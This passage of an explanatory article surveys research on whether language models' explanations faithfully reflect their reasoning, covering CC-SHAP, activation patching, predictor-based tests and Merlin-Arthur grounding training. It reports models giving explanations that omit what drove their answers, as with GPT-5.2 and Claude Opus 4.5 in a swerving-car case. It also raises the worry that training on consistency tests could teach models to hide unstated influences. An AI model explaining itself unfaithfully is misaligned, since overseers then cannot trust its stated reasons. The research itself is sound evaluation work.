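They also checked whether examples that passed an existing test had higher CC-SHAP scores. The match was closest for counterfactual edits, where 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task had a correlation of at least 0.1 and five had one of -0.1 or lower. With 100 examples per combination, chance alone would produce about nine of each, so the two methods seem weakly related.

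CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, while a test that adds a biasing hint needs only two runs of the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) left CC-SHAP out of experiments on larger models for this reason. CC-SHAP also needs the probabilities behind each output, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Parcalabescu and Frank tested only open models, and only in English. Even the largest of these models are small and old by now, so the trends may not hold for current systems.

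### What a high score can mean

GPT-2 had the highest average score in the comparison, 0.35, for its chains of thought on ComVE. It got 49% of those questions right, when guessing would get 50%. On the lobster question, its chain of thought consisted of "What is the problem?", "What is the solution?" and more of the same, and scored 0.425. Mistral's chat version scored 0.053 on that question with the explanation that lobsters are marine animals, so it makes no sense for them to live in the mountains.

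GPT-2's list can't be a faithful explanation, because it doesn't give any reasons. It scores well because the input words happened to affect the list and the answer in similar proportions, and the calculation doesn't involve what the text means. The 0.35 is unusual for GPT-2, whose other averages were all between -0.06 and 0.08, but one such case is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank say an advantage of CC-SHAP is that it gives informative scores for weak models that don't react to edits. This example makes that hard to accept without also reading the explanations.

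Another claimed advantage, stability, has the same drawback. When the researchers ran seven models three times on ComVE, the results of the existing tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP's results hardly changed, because the input contributions were almost equal even when the text differed. This makes the measurement reliable, but an explanation's faithfulness depends on what it says, which can change when the text does.

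A capable model can also get a high score for a false explanation. Suppose it has memorised that 3! is 6 but explains that it multiplied 1 × 2 × 3. Both the answer and the explanation depend on "3" and "!", so their input contributions could match closely even though the model never multiplied anything. Yeo and colleagues make the general point that input contributions show which words matter but not how the model processes them.

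Parcalabescu and Frank call similar contributions necessary for faithfulness, without claiming that they are sufficient. Even that seems too strong. In these experiments the answer is usually the letter of an option, so the labels "(A)" and "(B)" should matter a good deal to it, but a faithful explanation about where lobsters live doesn't need them. Similarly, if the colour of a car made no difference to a model's answer, the model still has to use the word for the colour to say so. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers inserted "outside" into a question about reading. In four of the five models, the contributions to the answer stayed about the same, while those to the explanation changed much more. They conclude that explanations need closer analysis, but the example also fits the simpler possibility that explaining is a different task from answering and draws on different words.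 A low score is better treated as a reason to check which words' contributions differ than as proof that the explanation is unfaithful.

Yeo and colleagues also object to the Shapley values themselves, because sentences with masked words are unlike normal text, the same problem as with blacked-out image patches. To test this, they gave a small Gemma 2 model statements that defied common sense, then swapped a few words so that the statements made sense, and kept the cases that the model judged correctly both times. The swapped words must have mattered, since they changed the verdict, but in the sensible versions they ranked above the remaining words by Shapley value only 12% of the time.

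Their alternative, activation patching, did so almost 95% of the time. It runs the model on the original and the altered question, copies internal activations from the original run into the altered one, one position and layer at a time, and measures how far the original output is restored. Their measure then compares the resulting maps for the answer and the explanation, much as CC-SHAP compares its lists. The comparison favored patching, because patching begins by swapping the words in question. Unlike CC-SHAP, it examines the network's layers, but it still measures similarity between two processes, and Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously defined how fine-grained a match faithfulness requires.

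The distinction matters more once developers train models on such tests. *Position* (2026) classes several tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness as forms of self-consistency and proposes using them as training objectives. One test would change the factors presented as decisive in a chain of thought and check whether the model then behaves as the chain implies. Training on these tests could make a model's answers depend on its stated reasons, at least for the kinds of changes developers try. It could also teach the model to keep its explanations consistent with its behavior under those changes while something it never mentions still affects its answers.

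## 2024–2026: image models, outside evidence and answers tied to documents

Parcalabescu and Frank built MM-SHAP for encoders, which can't write explanations, and first tried CC-SHAP on models that take only text. With decoders that accept pictures, they could use both measures together to ask whether a model relies on the picture as much for its answer as for its explanation. They tested four such models, each with seven billion parameters, in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), a paper for ICLR 2025.

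The researchers calculated text shares for longer outputs by first averaging each input token's contributions over the whole output, as in CC-SHAP. In the table, VQA is a set of open-ended questions about photographs. The VALSE accuracies cover the whole benchmark, and the other figures come from 100 examples per test.

| | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
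| VALSE, choosing between caption and foil (% right) | 83 | 85 | 79 | 88 |
| VALSE, judging one sentence alone (% right) | 50 | 56 | 59 | 76 |
| Text share, answers on VALSE (%) | 88 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Text share, post-hoc explanations on VALSE (%) | 71 | 85 | 87 | 85 |
| Text share, chains of thought on VALSE (%) | 64 | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc, VALSE | -0.04 | -0.06 | -0.05 | 0.12 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc, VQA | 0.22 | -0.07 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

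The scores in the first row overstate the models' ability, because the prompt showed the caption and the foil side by side and the models could compare the wording and pick the more ordinary sentence. When they had to judge one sentence alone, BakLLaVA called every sentence incorrect. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna tended to accept sentences. On plurals, it accepted 98% of the captions but rejected only 6% of the foils. Even mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, rejected just 25% of the foils about spatial relations. On this harder test, the decoders did not generally beat the encoders of 2019–2021.

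Text contributed more than the image in every answer setting, but the image contributed more to explanations than to answers. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image to explain an answer that hardly depended on it. The difference may partly come from what the models wrote. When LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was asked where the horse in a photograph was, its answer broke off at "The horse is on a", which can be written without seeing the photograph, and the text share was 97%. Its explanation described a street, a crosswalk and a rider, and the text share fell to 60%. Describing a scene draws more on the image than a short answer does, regardless of how the model arrived at the answer. A high text share also doesn't mean that a model ignored the image. mPLUG-Owl3 got 86% of the VQA questions right with a text share of 85%.

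The researchers conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than text-only ones. On VALSE, three of the four score slightly below zero, which fits that conclusion, but some text-only models had also scored below zero. On VQA, three of the four score above zero, and mPLUG-Owl3's 0.43 is higher than any average in the earlier text-only comparison. The tasks differ too much to rank these models firmly against text-only ones.

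Tests that edit the text worked badly on open-ended questions. They count almost any new wording as a new answer, so many scores were 0% or 100%. When the researchers inserted "trial-and-error" before "horse", BakLLaVA's answer changed from "On sidewalk" to "City intersection", which could be the same spot. CC-SHAP avoids this problem but takes 7 to 25 minutes of computing per example.

### Testing CC-SHAP on models with known reasons

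Testing whether CC-SHAP tracks faithfulness requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava create these by altering one copy of a model so that it falsely identifies Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it falsely identifies her as a lawyer. Both copies should deny that Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

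On such fact-checking questions, CC-SHAP favored the faithful explanation 54–60% of the time, across two models and both kinds of explanation. The figure was 47–56% for counting objects and for questions that take several steps. On a fourth task, analogies, scores ranged from 32% to 94%, but the edits seem to have failed there, since the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability in fewer than half the cases. These experiments put the false facts in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava changed one model's weights instead, CC-SHAP scored 54% on facts and 58% on counting for post-hoc explanations, so the method of editing doesn't seem to explain the weak results.

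CC-SHAP easily beat the other two measures for post-hoc explanations, which scored below 8%. Its lead is less impressive than it sounds because the other two give only coarse results, such as pass or fail, and a tie between the two explanations counts as a miss. No measure in the study, for either kind of explanation, beat chance on every task and model.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) gives a two-step question as another case, like the memorised 3!, in which matching input contributions would hide an unfaithful explanation. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared activity inside the network instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into a large set of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, with few active at once. They recorded the active features when a model answered directly and when it answered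 after a chain of thought, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. Then they deleted the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

Similarity was generally high, but it hardly predicted the effect of the deletion. Cases with above-median similarity had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two were unrelated. The experiment tests a measure related to CC-SHAP, not CC-SHAP itself, but it supports the point that self-consistency isn't enough for faithfulness. However, the drop may not measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues read the features at the point where the model commits to an answer, and they used only cases where both runs gave the same answer. Some of the shared features may therefore represent that answer, and deleting them would lower its probability even if the chain of thought had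 no effect on the answer.

### Explanations as predictions

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted a new test because, according to their summary of the work, the strongest models now tend to ignore biasing hints, so a test that depends on the hint changing the answer finds very little. Anthropic dropped the hint-based test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

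In the new test, a model decides, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the decision and has to guess what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_0$ without and $a_1$ with the explanation, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

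$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

A predictor that goes from 70% to 79% has closed 30% of the gap to 100%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the scores, averaged across five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped the predictors. They helped more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so the benefit doesn't come only from having sensible text to read.

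Unlike CC-SHAP, this test depends on the explanation's content. GPT-2's "What is the problem?" would not help a predictor. But an explanation can help predict a model's behavior without describing the process behind it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned facts about its own habits during training rather than observing its reasoning. Such an explanation may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how the model would treat the next patient, but it offers little protection against an influence that the model leaves out.

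One of their cases shows such an omission. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong for 5–15% of explanations, and the rate was still about 7% for the strongest models. Most of this doesn't look like concealed prejudice. When the models predicted people's income, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex or race made no difference.

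Each model explained each case only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can answer and explain the same input differently on another run, so one run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. This variation affects averages over thousands of cases less than it affects a judgment about a single explanation, including the one about the swerving car.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

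Parcalabescu's work at Aleph Alpha starts from the model's answer rather than its explanation. Companies often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages in their documents and a language model answers from them. They may also ask the model for a citation. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a post on Aleph Alpha's site from August 2026 or later, Parcalabescu objects that the model picks its quote after it has answered. The quote can be genuine even if the answer came from elsewhere, such as the model's training data. Even if asked for the quote first, the model might still choose one to suit an answer it was already going to give.

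She also doesn't expect to settle the matter by looking inside the model. She told Mariani that "black box" is the wrong name for a neural network, because researchers can record everything in it and rerun an experiment from a clean start, whereas a mouse remembers that it got an apple last time. But she said the network is "still impenetrable, because it's a pile of linear algebra".

Her alternative is to train the model so that its answers depend on the document. The method adapts the Merlin-Arthur protocol from complexity theory, in which a verifier must accept good proofs and resist misleading ones. Wäldchen and colleagues had already used it for image classifiers. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models. Parcalabescu is a co-author of this preprint, which shares its title with the post.

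Suppose a buyer finds a defect and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days later. One clause of the contract allows 10 working days for notice, and another requires it to be in writing. Merlin, the helper, keeps the 10-day clause and hides less useful text. Morgana, the adversary, hides the 10-day clause and leaves the one about written notice, which the letter satisfies. Arthur, the model in training, receives the input without a label showing who prepared it. Given Merlin's version, Arthur should answer that the notice is late, and given Morgana's, that the documents don't settle whether it is.

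Merlin and Morgana are procedures that need no training. The system ranks sentences by hiding one at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Merlin then hides the sentences that matter least, and Morgana hides those that matter most. Both hide a sentence by blocking the model's attention to it, which leaves no placeholder such as the black squares MM-SHAP uses. The system repeats the ranking throughout training, so Morgana keeps hiding whatever Arthur currently relies on.

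This also produces unanswerable questions without human labelling. Parcalabescu compares ordinary training to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, which encourages guessing. She thinks models should say when they don't know. "It's value-creating if you know when you don't know," she told Mariani, and she would find even a model with 30% accuracy useful if it reliably flagged the rest. Developers can set how much Morgana's cases count in training, but if those cases count for too much, Arthur will refuse questions it could have answered.

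### The grounding score

Completeness is how often Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's version of a document, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids being misled by Morgana's. The January 2026 version of the preprint counts either an abstention or a correct answer as sound. The later post counts only an abstention, because a model that still answers correctly without the evidence may be answering from memory. Figures from the two are therefore not comparable.

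The post combines the two kinds of failure into one effective error rate, $\varepsilon$, and uses it to calculate a lower bound in bits:

$$1-H(\varepsilon),\qquad H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely outcomes, here whether an answer is correct. $H(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty that remains. At an error rate of 5% it is 0.29 bits, so the bound is 0.71. The bound falls to 0.53 at 10% and 0.19 at 25%. Parcalabescu calculates the bound only for questions that the model gets right with the original documents, so that weak and strong models are comparable. The result is the grounding score, a lower bound on how much of the model's correct answering came from the document it was given.

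The score shows only that the model used the document, not that the document is true or that any explanation the model adds is faithful. Parcalabescu writes that a number like this applies to a single answer after the fact, but both error rates are averages over a test set, so the score can't be used to confirm that the model relied on the document for one particular answer.

Her claim that a weak Morgana only makes the score too pessimistic also needs a qualification. If Morgana fails to remove the decisive sentence, Arthur answers and the strict definition counts this as a failure, so the score is too low. But if Morgana removes that sentence and leaves nothing misleading behind, Arthur abstains easily. A stronger adversary might have found a version that misled Arthur, so in this case the score may be too high.

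The preprint's clearest gains are on HotpotQA, whose questions each need several facts and always have an answer. Ordinary training lowered the soundness of three small models from 35–51% to 24–28%, presumably because it never rewarded them for abstaining. Merlin-Arthur training raised soundness to 90–92%, but completeness was 90–94%, compared with 98–99% after ordinary training. On TriviaQA, Merlin-Arthur training produced no better soundness than ordinary training, and Qwen3-4B did worse with it (85%, compared with 92%).

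The post covers five benchmarks and models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the evidence was insufficient, wrong answers fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy on the original documents stayed the same. All the models were instructed to abstain when the documents didn't support an answer, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference. The grounding score reached 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings, which corresponds to an effective error rate of roughly 8% to 9%.

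### A test on legal files

Aleph Alpha also tried the method on the public case files for a hydrogen pipeline in Germany. The test had 100 questions, each about whether the project met a legal condition, and 22 of them couldn't be settled from the files. An internal model with 30 billion parameters, trained with the protocol on very different data, identified 20 of those 22. The same model trained without the protocol identified 11. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 identified 16 each, and Claude Opus 5 identified 6.

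This is the company's own test, and every system answered each item once. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20 and 16 but is unlikely to explain the one between 20 and 11, though all the items concern one project. The company's model also gave the fewest wrong verdicts, 5 compared with 15 for Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall. The company's model must therefore have declined to answer at least ten of the 78 items that the files did settle. Parcalabescu accepts this because a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one, and she calls the evaluation small and early.

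One item asked whether the project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The files include a request for an exemption for one protected area but don't establish the grounds the law requires, so the correct verdict was "inconclusive". The company's model gave that verdict, but part of its stated reason was that the files contain no record of anyone applying for an exemption, which conflicts with Parcalabescu's own reading.
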